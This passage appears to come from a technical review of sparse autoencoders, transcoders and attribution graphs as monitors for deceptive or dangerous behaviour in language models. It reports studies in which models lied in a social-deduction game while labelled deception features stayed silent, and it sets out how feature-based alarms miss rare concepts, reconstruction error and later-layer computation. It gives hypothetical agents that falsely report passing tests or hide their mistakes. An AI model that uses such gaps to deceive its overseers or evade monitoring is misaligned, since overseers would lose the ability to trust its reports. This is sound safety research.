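The other is the chance of finding unexpected concepts, such as the internal conflict in the forgetting case. Templeton and colleagues also cite research on a model that had learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers first probed for which squares held black and white pieces. Later work found that the model instead represented which pieces belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent, so a probe for colour was looking for the wrong distinction.

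The team tested its argument on seven concepts. For each, it took the one or two positive and negative examples that could identify the feature, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction much like the one a simple probe would use, and the team then steered Claude with it.

| Result | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Both the feature and the simple direction steered Claude usefully | Gender bias, agreement |
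| Only the feature did | Secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI, making methamphetamine |

The team also read the texts that most activated the simple directions and could not interpret any of them.

This comparison favours features. The team chose cases where steering with the feature had already worked, so the feature was certain to succeed. It adjusted the strength of the simple directions by hand and judged the results by eye. Most importantly, one or two examples are very few for a probe. Templeton and colleagues say that with more data, other methods may work as well as features or better, and that features are probably most valuable for uncovering unexpected concepts. The comparison also did not measure how well either method works for detection, which is what a monitor needs. Later, larger comparisons with trained probes examined this.

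### Representing a lie and telling one

A feature could pass both checks, by being active on texts about deception and making the model deceptive when someone increases its activation, and still be useless for catching lies. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

A broad range of human writing includes many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. A model trained on it needs some representation of these things to predict how the stories continue, so even a model that never lied to anyone would probably have features for deception. The steering experiments also show that the model can produce the behaviour. But neither the existence of these features nor the steering results can show whether the model is lying in a given conversation.

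Another of the team's experiments clearly shows the danger of reading too much into a feature's label. The team asked Claude innocuous questions about itself, including "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?", and removed the features that were also active on a question about the weather. One of the most active remaining features was for artificial intelligence becoming self-aware, escaping human control and threatening humanity. Others were for ghosts and souls, being trapped, and people who say they are fine without meaning it.

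These features may be active for harmless reasons. Templeton and colleagues point out that Claude might use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that it was trained to be harmless, or features for emotions when telling a user that it has none. The comparison with a weather question also removes very little. It leaves in anything related to a user talking to an AI about itself, and human writing on that subject often describes dangerous robots. A monitor that used the dangerous-AI feature might therefore raise an alarm whenever someone asked the model how it was.

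Templeton and colleagues say that many of their features seem plausibly useful for safety, but that their work does not show that any of them actually are.

### Features that stay silent

Specificity, in Anthropic's sense, is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. A monitor also needs sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. A feature can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose 200 passages out of 100,000 contain a lie, and a feature is active on 50 passages, 45 of them with lies. Its specificity is 90%, and its top examples would look excellent. But its sensitivity is only 22.5%, so it misses more than three-quarters of the passages that contain a lie.

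Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure, because generating unbiased texts about a concept is difficult and a feature may stand for something narrower than its label. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation. This is a good result, but it provides little evidence about abstract concepts, because the bridge is a famous landmark with a distinctive name.

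Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity on a large scale by having language models write new texts that resembled a feature's activating examples, then checking whether the feature was active on them. This method doesn't need a label, so a badly worded description can't distort the result. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to activate on the new texts, although human raters confirmed that the texts resembled the originals. One possible cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases.

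Tian and colleagues also found that across seven types of SAE, average feature sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature for a rare danger, but each of its features may be less reliable for monitoring.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested labelled deception features on models that were lying. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The model joins in the sixth round as the hidden leader of one faction, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the model will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models lied at least once.

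The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with Google's Gemma Scope maps. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active, and its activity is hard to interpret because every player in this game has a secret. A fair test would check whether the feature is equally active when the model admits its role.

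Steering did no better. In a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 features related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Whether they turned the features up or all the way down, the model kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Turning down a banana feature with the same tool did stop the model from mentioning bananas. This fits the suspicion that the labels describe subjects. Suppressing a subject can keep a model from talking about it, but a model can lie about its team without mentioning deception.

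The study is preliminary, as its authors say. They ran between two and 30 trials per model and instructed each model to play ruthlessly to win. A model may represent bluffing in a game differently from deceiving a user about its work. Still, a monitor built on these labels would have missed most of the clearest lies in the study.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. Using maps of two Llama models of different sizes and 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading, they compared the average strength of every feature between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. The two groups of responses were visibly separate on a plot. In the smaller model's map, the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades, and quantity fields in structured data.

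None of these features is about dishonesty. A response that places an order contains more trading language than a refusal, so the features may reflect what the response looked like rather than the model's intentions. With 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features would also differ between the two kinds of response by chance. To count as a detector, the pattern would have to work on new scenarios, including ones where an honest model makes a legal trade.

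### Judging features by their effects

Labels based on top examples describe the texts in which a feature appears. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) argues that such labels leave out what the feature contributes to the model's computation, and proposes reading that contribution from the model's weights.

Their method uses the fact that a model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a vector for that token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the push that feature i gives to token t is

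push(i, t) = dᵢ · uₜ

where uₜ is the vector for token t. No example texts are needed. For one feature in Gemma 2, the tokens with the highest scores include "freezer", "ice" and "cold". For another, they include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". The second feature promotes words for trust and its opposite together, so its activity would tell us that trust is at issue without telling us whether the model trusts anyone.

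Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and, as the model represents them, similar meanings, and if its influence is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two sizes of Gemma 2 pass this test, averaged over the layers. That share depends on the cut-offs they chose, and a feature can fail the test and still be meaningful. A feature for deception could easily fail, because people can deceive each other in any words.

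To check whether the scores predict real effects, Liu and Deng set features to zero on the texts that activated them most. They paired each semantic feature with a control, a feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had failed the test. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing the control did.

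Liu and Deng also found features that affect attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Some change which earlier tokens the current token draws on, and others make later tokens more likely to draw on the current one. Removing features of the first kind changed attention at least 43 times as much as the controls did, taking the median in each experiment. Such a feature may not correspond to any recognisable words, and a description of its top examples would not reveal what it does.

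Setting a feature to zero is in one respect a fairer test than clamping it at five times its maximum, because it only removes activity that was already there. To test a candidate deception feature this way, one would take a prompt on which the model lies, set the feature to zero, and check whether the model still lies. This makes sense only if the feature is active during the lie. If the deception features in Llama were as inactive as most of those in Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues had little to remove when they turned them down, and the lies may have depended on features with other labels or on something the map had not captured.

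## Estimating what a one-layer map misses, and adding more layers

When an alarm built on features does not go off, either the model is behaving well or the map has missed something. A map of one layer, such as Anthropic's map of Claude 3 Sonnet, may have no feature for the relevant concept, or the evidence may lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The model may also form the concept in a later layer, or cause harm through a step in its computation that no list of active concepts would show.

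### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues used London boroughs to test how complete their largest dictionary was, because Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. They gave the model a prompt naming a borough, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A human rater then judged whether any description picked out the borough specifically. They found features for about 60% of the 32 boroughs, which left about 13 without one.

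This figure is rough. The team may have overlooked some features, because a feature that matters can rank well below fifth. The Lakers feature in the Kobe Bryant test, for example, ranked 70th by activity. On the other hand, the rater's standard was not very strict. Under the same rules, a feature described as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely have counted as a feature for Feynman.

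The team also looked at which concepts get a feature. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appears in text like the SAEs' training data. Common concepts almost always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature at a frequency slightly below

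1 / (number of live features)

For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, that is around one mention in 12 million tokens, or one per hundred novels. When the team adjusted for the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. If the pattern continues, a dictionary will need about a billion live features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

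This makes sense because an SAE has a limited number of features, and training puts them where they lower the average loss most. A feature that is useful on one token in a billion lowers the average a thousandth as much as an equally helpful feature for one token in a million, so training usually leaves the rarer feature out.

A map is especially likely to lack features for the rare, dangerous concepts that a safety team cares about most, because very little of the training text is about them. The Claude map has several features for deception, which is a common subject. But a monitor may need to detect something far more specific, such as an AI agent editing a log to hide its own mistake, or a particular method of making a toxin.

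A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Similarly, features for software logs, altered records and concealment might together indicate that an agent is covering up a mistake, and a monitor could raise an alarm when all three are active. But someone would have to think of that combination in advance, which removes much of the map's advantage over a probe.

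Templeton and colleagues give a more hopeful argument. Their feature for insecure code is active both on vulnerable programs and on abstract discussions of security, although nobody trained it to connect the two. If this is typical, an SAE trained on essays about a danger might also detect real instances of it. Templeton and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary, and there is reason for doubt, because most of Gemma's deception features were inactive in the lying game.

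A safety team might also be able to get a feature for a rare danger without a larger dictionary, by adding many examples of it to the SAE's training data. The experiment could not test this. Its SAEs learned from text very similar to Claude's own training text, so the researchers couldn't tell whether an SAE learns a feature because the concept is common in the SAE's data or in the model's. Adding examples would help much less if the model's data matters most.

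### What a complete map would cost

Templeton and colleagues did not know how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, but thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They expected a complete map of every layer to take much more compute than training Claude, and concluded that the field needs far more efficient methods.

Going from 12 million live features to a billion is an increase of about 83 times. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, as Templeton and colleagues assume in one estimate, the number of tokens must also grow 83 times. Compute depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of tokens, so it would grow about 7,000 times. With the slower growth in tokens that OpenAI measured on GPT-4, it would grow about 1,500 times. Both rough estimates cover a single layer and assume that the share of dead features stays the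 same, though that share rose steeply with size in Anthropic's three dictionaries.

Templeton and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the compute needed. One is to divide the dictionary into groups and run only a few of them on each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The other is to use gradients, which carry information about what affects the model's output, so the SAE can learn rare features from less data.

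Whether a monitor needs a complete map depends on its job. A company that wants to detect five known dangers needs good features for those five, and can check whether it has them. It doesn't need features for the London boroughs. But every missing feature makes a map less likely to reveal a danger nobody anticipated. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness among the field's open problems.

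### The unexplained part of each activation

Every activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error:

a = â + e

A linear probe with direction p uses both parts, because its score is

a · p = â · p + e · p

Suppose, as a made-up example, that while a model deceives its user, the total score is 3.0, of which 0.4 comes from the reconstruction and 2.6 from the error. A probe would easily detect the deception. An alarm built on features could use only the 0.4, no matter how the features were combined. The error in the Claude map can be up to 35% of the variance, which is large enough for this to happen.

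The error is partly predictable from the activation, which makes it matter more than random noise would. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error of public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and one Llama 3.1 model. They fitted linear predictions of the error on 150,000 activations from general text and tested them on about 97,000 others. The predictions accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length and, depending on the SAE, 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself. SAEs seem to consistently fail to learn whole groups of directions.

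Larger SAEs mostly have trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues showed this by multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant to predict a larger SAE's error. The predictions were good, though they got worse as the difference in size grew. If a small map represents a passage badly, a larger map trained the same way will probably do relatively badly on it too.

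Part of the error may remain no matter how large the dictionary gets. Engels and colleagues subtracted the linearly predictable part of the error and called the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, at a fixed level of sparsity, nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the total variance as dictionaries grew. For example, a small SAE might leave 30% of the variance unexplained, half of it linearly predictable, and a larger one might leave 20% unexplained, a quarter of it linearly predictable. In both cases, nonlinear error would be 15% of the variance.

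They think the predictable part contains most of the concepts that a larger map would learn. Two further results support this. When they trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well and had less interpretable features. The size of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict. If so, training a larger map would recover some of what is missing, but the nonlinear part would need a different method, perhaps because it doesn't consist of sparse directions.

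The language model uses information in the error, including the nonlinear part. Researchers can test this by replacing an activation with its reconstruction, letting the later layers run as usual, and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Engels and colleagues did this separately for the two parts of the error and found that leaving out either part made predictions worse in proportion to that part's size.

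According to Engels and colleagues, an earlier researcher found that SAE errors hurt the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later work found that the errors do about as much damage as random changes of the same size that point from one real activation towards another.

However, average prediction quality on ordinary text doesn't show whether a monitor would work. If a map lost all information about a danger that comes up on one token in a million, the average would barely change. We should instead measure how much the reconstruction loses on the dangerous cases.

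A monitor can measure how badly the map does on each token by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation. An alarm that went off at every large error would mostly flag the kinds of text that SAEs always reconstruct badly. It might be better to look for errors much larger than the linear prediction, which would mean that the map is failing in an unusual way. Engels and colleagues used ordinary text, so someone would have to test whether deception or dangerous requests produce such errors.

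Searching for better feature strengths while the model runs reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more, so some of what one layer's map leaves out is easier to recover from the maps of those earlier layers.

### Concepts that form after the mapped layer

Training adjusts all of a model's layers together, so several layers may each contribute part of a concept. Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition and believe it affects many features in large models. A map of the residual stream avoids only part of the problem, because the stream at layer 20 contains nothing from layer 21 onwards.

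Suppose a model has 40 layers and we have a map of layer 20. The model adds 0.2 of a concept's direction at layer 12, 0.3 at layer 18 and 0.9 at layer 26. The concept's final strength is 1.4, but at layer 20 it is 0.5. If the feature activates only at a strength of 0.7 or more, the alarm does not go off.

In other cases, there may be nothing to find at layer 20. For example, a coding agent's tests might fail, and the user might then ask whether they passed. Features for the failed tests and the user's question might be active at layer 20, but they would be equally active before an honest answer. If the model only selects a false answer at layer 26, no feature in the layer-20 map can distinguish the lie from an honest answer.

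Waiting for the next token only partly helps. When layer 20 processes a token, it can use only what the first 19 layers computed for earlier tokens. A result computed at layer 26 can therefore reach layer 20 on a later token only through the words the model writes. Once the agent has written that the tests passed, its middle layers can process this claim together with the failed results, and a feature for false statements might become active. That might be useful to someone reviewing the conversation afterwards. But if the agent had deleted a file instead of making a false claim, the warning would come too late to prevent the deletion.

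The Claude map includes an example of a partly finished computation. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and looked at which features pushed it towards "sad" rather than "happy". The top two were a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness. They concluded that the middle layer had already partly predicted John's mood, and that later layers would also process his statement further.

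A map of a later layer would reflect more of the model's computation. But the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, and an abstract state such as an intention to mislead may be harder to find there. Mapping every layer, as Google did for Gemma 3, avoids having to choose one. Separate maps could still split one concept into several features, each too weak to trigger an alarm.

### What the model does with its concepts

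Even a perfect list of the concepts in every layer would leave out how the model uses them. Suppose a company gives an assistant a password to keep secret. Features for passwords and confidentiality will probably be active both when the assistant refuses to reveal it and when it gives it away. The difference may be that attention copies the password into the reply only in the second case. An alarm based on the two features would then go off in both cases or in neither.

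Attention is difficult to describe with features. A model has many attention heads, each of which selects information from earlier tokens, and Templeton and colleagues expect that the model spreads many attention functions over several heads. Anthropic's team made this problem a priority. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe ideas they tried and ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

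A safety team choosing among candidate features would benefit from knowing which ones the model uses. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. If this preliminary result holds up, a team could set aside features that have little influence before testing them.

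### How the misses combine

Each gap reduces what the alarm can catch, and the reductions multiply. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a model does something dangerous in 1,000 conversations, spread evenly over many concepts. If 60% of those concepts have a feature, the map covers 600 of the conversations. If each feature is active in 80% of the cases it should detect, 480 are left, so the alarm catches at most 48%.

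The alarm would probably catch fewer. If a quarter of those activations are too weak to trigger it, 360 conversations remain. If investigators have also overlooked or mislabelled one in ten of the relevant features, the total falls to 324, so the alarm misses about two-thirds of the dangerous conversations.

The assumption that the conversations are evenly spread also favours the map. If the 60% of concepts with a feature are the common ones, and account for only 30% of the dangerous conversations, the alarm catches 24% of those conversations before any losses from thresholds and labels. However, a general feature for concealment might catch some conversations whose more specific concept has no feature, so the 48% is an upper limit only if that never happens.

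Longer conversations give the alarm more chances to detect a concept, but only if the map has a feature for it. Suppose the model produces ten incriminating tokens, and the feature has an independent 80% chance of being active on each. It will almost certainly be active at least once. But if the concept has no feature, the map will miss all ten tokens. So if the map covers 60% of concepts, the alarm can't catch more than 60% of the conversations, however long they are.

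Adding a second map as a backup has a similar problem, because the two maps would probably tend to miss the same cases. If each missed 52% of cases independently, both would miss the same case only 27% of the time. But if the maps were trained on similar text, they would tend to lack the same rare concepts, and Engels and colleagues found that SAEs of different sizes have large errors on the same tokens. A different kind of backup, such as a probe that reads the whole activation, would be more likely to catch what the map misses.

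### Maps that cover several layers

Researchers have developed several kinds of map for concepts that span layers. Some cover the MLP, a small network that follows attention in each layer and processes each token separately.

| Type of map | What it reads | What it tries to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one layer | The same activations |
| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers | The activations at all those layers |
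| Transcoder | The input to one layer's MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each feature's own layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

A crosscoder gives each concept a single strength for all the layers it covers. For layers 20 and 26, feature i has the strength

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ²⁰ · a²⁰ + eᵢ²⁶ · a²⁶ + bᵢ)

where a²⁰ and a²⁶ are the activations at the two layers and eᵢ²⁰ and eᵢ²⁶ are the feature's encoder weights for them. The feature also has a separate direction for each layer, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild that layer's activation. In the earlier example, the concept had a strength of only 0.5 at layer 20 but 1.4 at layer 26. A crosscoder covering both layers could combine these into one feature that is clearly active. All the layers finish before the software draws the next token, so a monitor could still act before the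 model writes anything.

Transcoders also let researchers trace how features at one layer affect features at the next. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so its features describe a step in the computation, whereas an SAE describes a state because it rebuilds the activation it was given.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined the two ideas in a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

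ŷ(ℓ) = sum of fᵢ dᵢ(k → ℓ), over every feature i at every layer k up to ℓ

where dᵢ(k → ℓ) is the direction that feature i, which reads at layer k, writes at layer ℓ. If a model builds up one concept over five layers, a cross-layer transcoder can represent it with a single feature that writes to all five. Separate transcoders might need five features.

Anthropic trained these transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those totals cover all the layers, so the small model has an average of fewer than 600,000 features per layer, compared with 34 million for the one layer mapped in Claude 3 Sonnet. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a single cross-layer feature can replace several ordinary ones. But if concept frequency limits transcoders as it limits SAEs, a team with a fixed number of features has to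 choose between covering more layers and covering rarer concepts.

The extra directions also add many parameters. In a model with 17 MLP layers, a feature at the first layer needs 17 directions and a feature at the last needs one, for an average of nine. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a smaller example, with 49,152 features at each of 12 layers, or 589,824 in all, and activations of 768 numbers. If every feature writes to its own layer and all later ones, the transcoder has about 3.4 billion parameters, roughly 40 times as many as the layers of a standard language model of that shape. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that training a cross-layer transcoder can require significant cost and effort, which are spread across later investigations. They add that single-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, can still give useful results.

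### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues used their transcoder to build attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrived at one particular output token. The graph's nodes include the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the possible outputs. Each connection from a feature s to a later feature t has the strength

A = fₛ w

where fₛ is the strength of the first feature and w is how strongly it is connected to the second on this prompt. The strengths of all the connections into a feature add up to its score before the threshold. An investigator can start from a suspicious output and work backwards through the features that contributed to it most.

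In one example, the 18-layer model correctly completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word increased the activity of features for writing its first letter in the right position, and these led to a feature for writing "DAG". A list of active features would have included most of these features but not shown how they were connected.

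To measure how much of the model these features capture, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs with the transcoder and ran the resulting model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. On the other half, the transcoder's errors, which can accumulate from layer to layer, changed the prediction. The match rate over all text would probably be higher, because the test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

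For an attribution graph, the team therefore adds the missing pieces back. On the prompt being studied, they record the transcoder's error at every layer and token, insert it as an extra node, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These additions make the result match the original exactly, but it could still reach the same answer through different computations. To check, the team changes individual features in the original model and compares the effects with the graph. They mostly agreed, with some deviations.

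Error nodes represent the parts of the model's computation that the features don't capture. They have no incoming connections, so an investigator who traces a false answer back to an error node learns that something uncaptured contributed to it, but not what it was or where it came from. This is still more informative than a monitor that gives no warning, since the graph at least shows how much of the answer is unexplained.

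Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" seemed to have almost no effect, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role was to influence attention. In the leaked password example, the graph might show that the password went into the reply without explaining why attention selected it.

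Attribution graphs are also too large to read in full, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The team's default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes with only a 20% reduction in the behaviour explained, but an investigator must often still examine hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. These settings keep whatever most affects the chosen output token, so they could remove a hidden motive that only slightly changes the wording of a reply. Because the graphs take so much reading, the method is suited to audits or to investigating an alarm that has already gone off.

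### Where these methods stand in 2026

Researchers have worked on most of these weaknesses since 2025. The Transformer Circuits Thread lists work from July 2025 that adds attention to attribution graphs, and a toy model from August in which a transcoder fails to reproduce the original mechanism. By April 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature maps and tools for exploring them, had announced circuit tracing with attention for outside users. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, four teams jointly trained and compared 11 types of transcoder on several models. People outside the large companies can now try these methods on open models, but covering rare concepts still takes extra resources, even with better tools.

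The teams that led this work have become less interested in complete maps. Anthropic writes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that SAEs and attribution graphs have taught it a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", because their outputs are still complex. Lindsey writes that his team now focuses on catching misbehaviour that the model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

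The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a newer method that covers every layer without a dictionary. It measures how small changes to one layer's activations affect what the model computes later, and averages this over many tokens. This gives one table of numbers per layer, which researchers use to translate an activation into words. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it was more reliable than the original at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

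This way of looking for a concept that forms at layer 26 takes far fewer resources, but it may also miss things. According to the paper that introduced the J-lens, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger volume of automatic processing. A method that translates activations into words may work best on what the model could have put into words anyway, so the lens might not reveal a dangerous behaviour that depended on the automatic processing.

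Monitoring plain neurons would take even fewer resources, if Cammarata is right that most of them mainly represent one concept. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he extends this claim to models with up to trillions of parameters. But a model has a fixed number of neurons, and he describes the typical neuron as having related concepts clustered around its central one. A rare danger might therefore share its neuron with several harmless concepts, and an alarm on that neuron would have to distinguish the danger from them.

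## Checking that the features are stable units

An SAE's features depend on how researchers trained it as well as on the model. The training choices include the size of the SAE's dictionary, its sparsity penalty and its random starting weights. If a safety team builds an alarm on a "deception" feature that exists only because of those choices, it may lose the feature the next time it trains an SAE, which it will probably have to do whenever the model changes. The feature may also respond to most kinds of deception but not others, for reasons that have more to do with the SAE than with the model.

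### Splitting

As a dictionary grows, several narrower features often replace one broad feature. Researchers call this feature splitting. In Anthropic's maps of Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had 11.

Splitting can help an investigator who wants finer distinctions, but it makes a monitor harder to build. Suppose a deception feature splits into 20, for things like false alibis, forged invoices and bluffing at cards. An alarm on only one of them will miss most deception, so the team has to find them all. The false alarms also add up. If each feature is active on 0.1% of harmless requests, and no two are active on the same request, an alarm that goes off when any of the 20 is active has a false positive rate of 2%.

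In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found reasons to doubt that splitting eventually stops at a definitive list of basic concepts. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE's performance, so it had been missing something. Others could replace similar features that it already had. The researchers then trained another SAE on the feature directions and found that many features were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

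So small dictionaries are incomplete, and the features of large ones aren't basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest that people who still want to use SAEs should choose the dictionary size that suits their task. That seems sensible for a monitor, but the team building it would need labelled examples to find out which size works, and one of the map's supposed advantages was that it didn't need labels.

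### Absorption

Splitting does more damage when the broad feature remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. This is called feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty encourages it.

Suppose activations have two dimensions. The direction (1, 0) stands for deception, and (0, 1) stands for whatever is particular to a coding assistant falsely reporting that its tests passed. An ordinary lie produces the activation (1, 0). A false test report is also a deception, so it produces (1, 1). Here are two dictionaries that an SAE might learn:

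| Dictionary | Active features on a false test report | Rebuilt activation | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Both, at 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | Only the second, at 1.41 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. Its penalty would also be lower if it were based on the number of active features. To use the second dictionary, the SAE has to turn the deception feature off during false test reports. Encoder weights of (1, −1) do this, because they give a score of 1 on an ordinary lie and 0 on a false test report.

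Suppose the assistant deceives its users in 1,000 replies, 300 of which are false test reports. An alarm on the deception feature misses those 300, so it catches at most 700. For a coding assistant, the false test reports may be the cases that matter most. Checking the feature's label wouldn't reveal the problem, because the feature still fires only on deception.

Absorption differs from a missing concept because the information is still in the map, under another feature. A linear probe with the direction (1, 0) would score 1 on both kinds of lie. The deception feature's own direction would also score 1 on both if the team scored the activation against it directly, without the encoder, but these scores would be subject to the interference that the encoder is meant to remove.

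Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They studied a simple property, a word's first letter, because they could know the right answer for every token. Some features that seemed to stand for "starts with S" were inactive on particular words starting with S. On "short", for example, a feature for that word was active instead. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not solve the problem.

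Spelling is very different from deception, and it is unclear how often absorption affects safety features. Researchers could see the failures in the spelling task because they knew the correct answers, which nobody has for deception. Absorption might explain why some deception features were inactive in the lying game that DeLeeuw and colleagues ran, if a narrower feature for bluffing in party games activated instead. Researchers could check this easily by scoring the saved activations against the directions of the inactive features.

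### Changing only the random seed

An SAE starts training with random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. If features depended only on the model, changing the seed should make little difference to which features the SAE finds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether features are stable by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. They found the same problem across several layers, three language models and several types of SAE. SAEs that use ReLU and the L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This is a drawback of TopK, which is one of the methods researchers adopted to get rid of shrinkage.

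A feature that appears with only one seed may still be meaningful. There may be many reasonable ways to divide up the same activations, and each training run may find one of them. Paulo and Belrose take roughly this view, describing the features as a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of what the model uses. An auditor can still use such a feature as a clue, since it may lead to real evidence.

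A monitor has to keep working after someone retrains the map, so its developers should train several maps with different seeds and prefer features that recur across them. A recurring feature could still be an artefact, because the same method can produce the same error every time. Absorption is probably one such error. The developers could also train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights. A feature that also appears there probably reflects patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned.

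### When "unsafe" is not one feature

"Unsafe" may be too broad a property for any single feature. A request for a phishing email and a request for a nerve agent have little in common except that the model should refuse both. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which refusal depends on many directions at once. It argues that the ordinary sparsity penalty treats features as independent and can therefore break one broad concept into weakly related fragments.

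Their remedy is to tell the SAE which parts of an activation tend to go together. They average the activations over each prompt in a labelled set, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on similar subjects. They then draw a graph in which each node is one of the positions in the activation, and link two positions if their values follow a similar pattern across the prompts. For each feature direction, the SAE pays an extra penalty:

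penalty = Σ Aᵤᵥ (fᵤ/√degᵤ − fᵥ/√degᵥ)², summed over linked positions u and v

Here fᵤ is the direction's value at position u, Aᵤᵥ is the strength of the link between u and v, and degᵤ is the total strength of all the links at u. If two positions have a link of strength 1 and no other links, the penalty is (fᵤ − fᵥ)², which is 1 for the direction (1, 0) and 0 for (0.71, 0.71). Training therefore favours directions that treat linked positions alike. Another term in the loss rewards the SAE for features that predict whether a prompt is harmful.

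Yeon and colleagues used the resulting directions to steer models towards refusing harmful requests. Their score was the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. On Llama-3-8B, replacing a standard SAE with the graph version raised this score by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 points on HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests. Everything else in the system stayed the same, so the graph penalty probably caused the gain. Attackers with access to the model's internals could still substantially weaken the defence.

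This is good evidence that the penalty produces better directions for steering, but only indirect evidence that safety is spread over many features. The main comparison also doesn't test whether the same features appear when training is repeated with a new random seed. Like a probe, the method needs labelled prompts, so it is suited to dangers that someone has already thought of.
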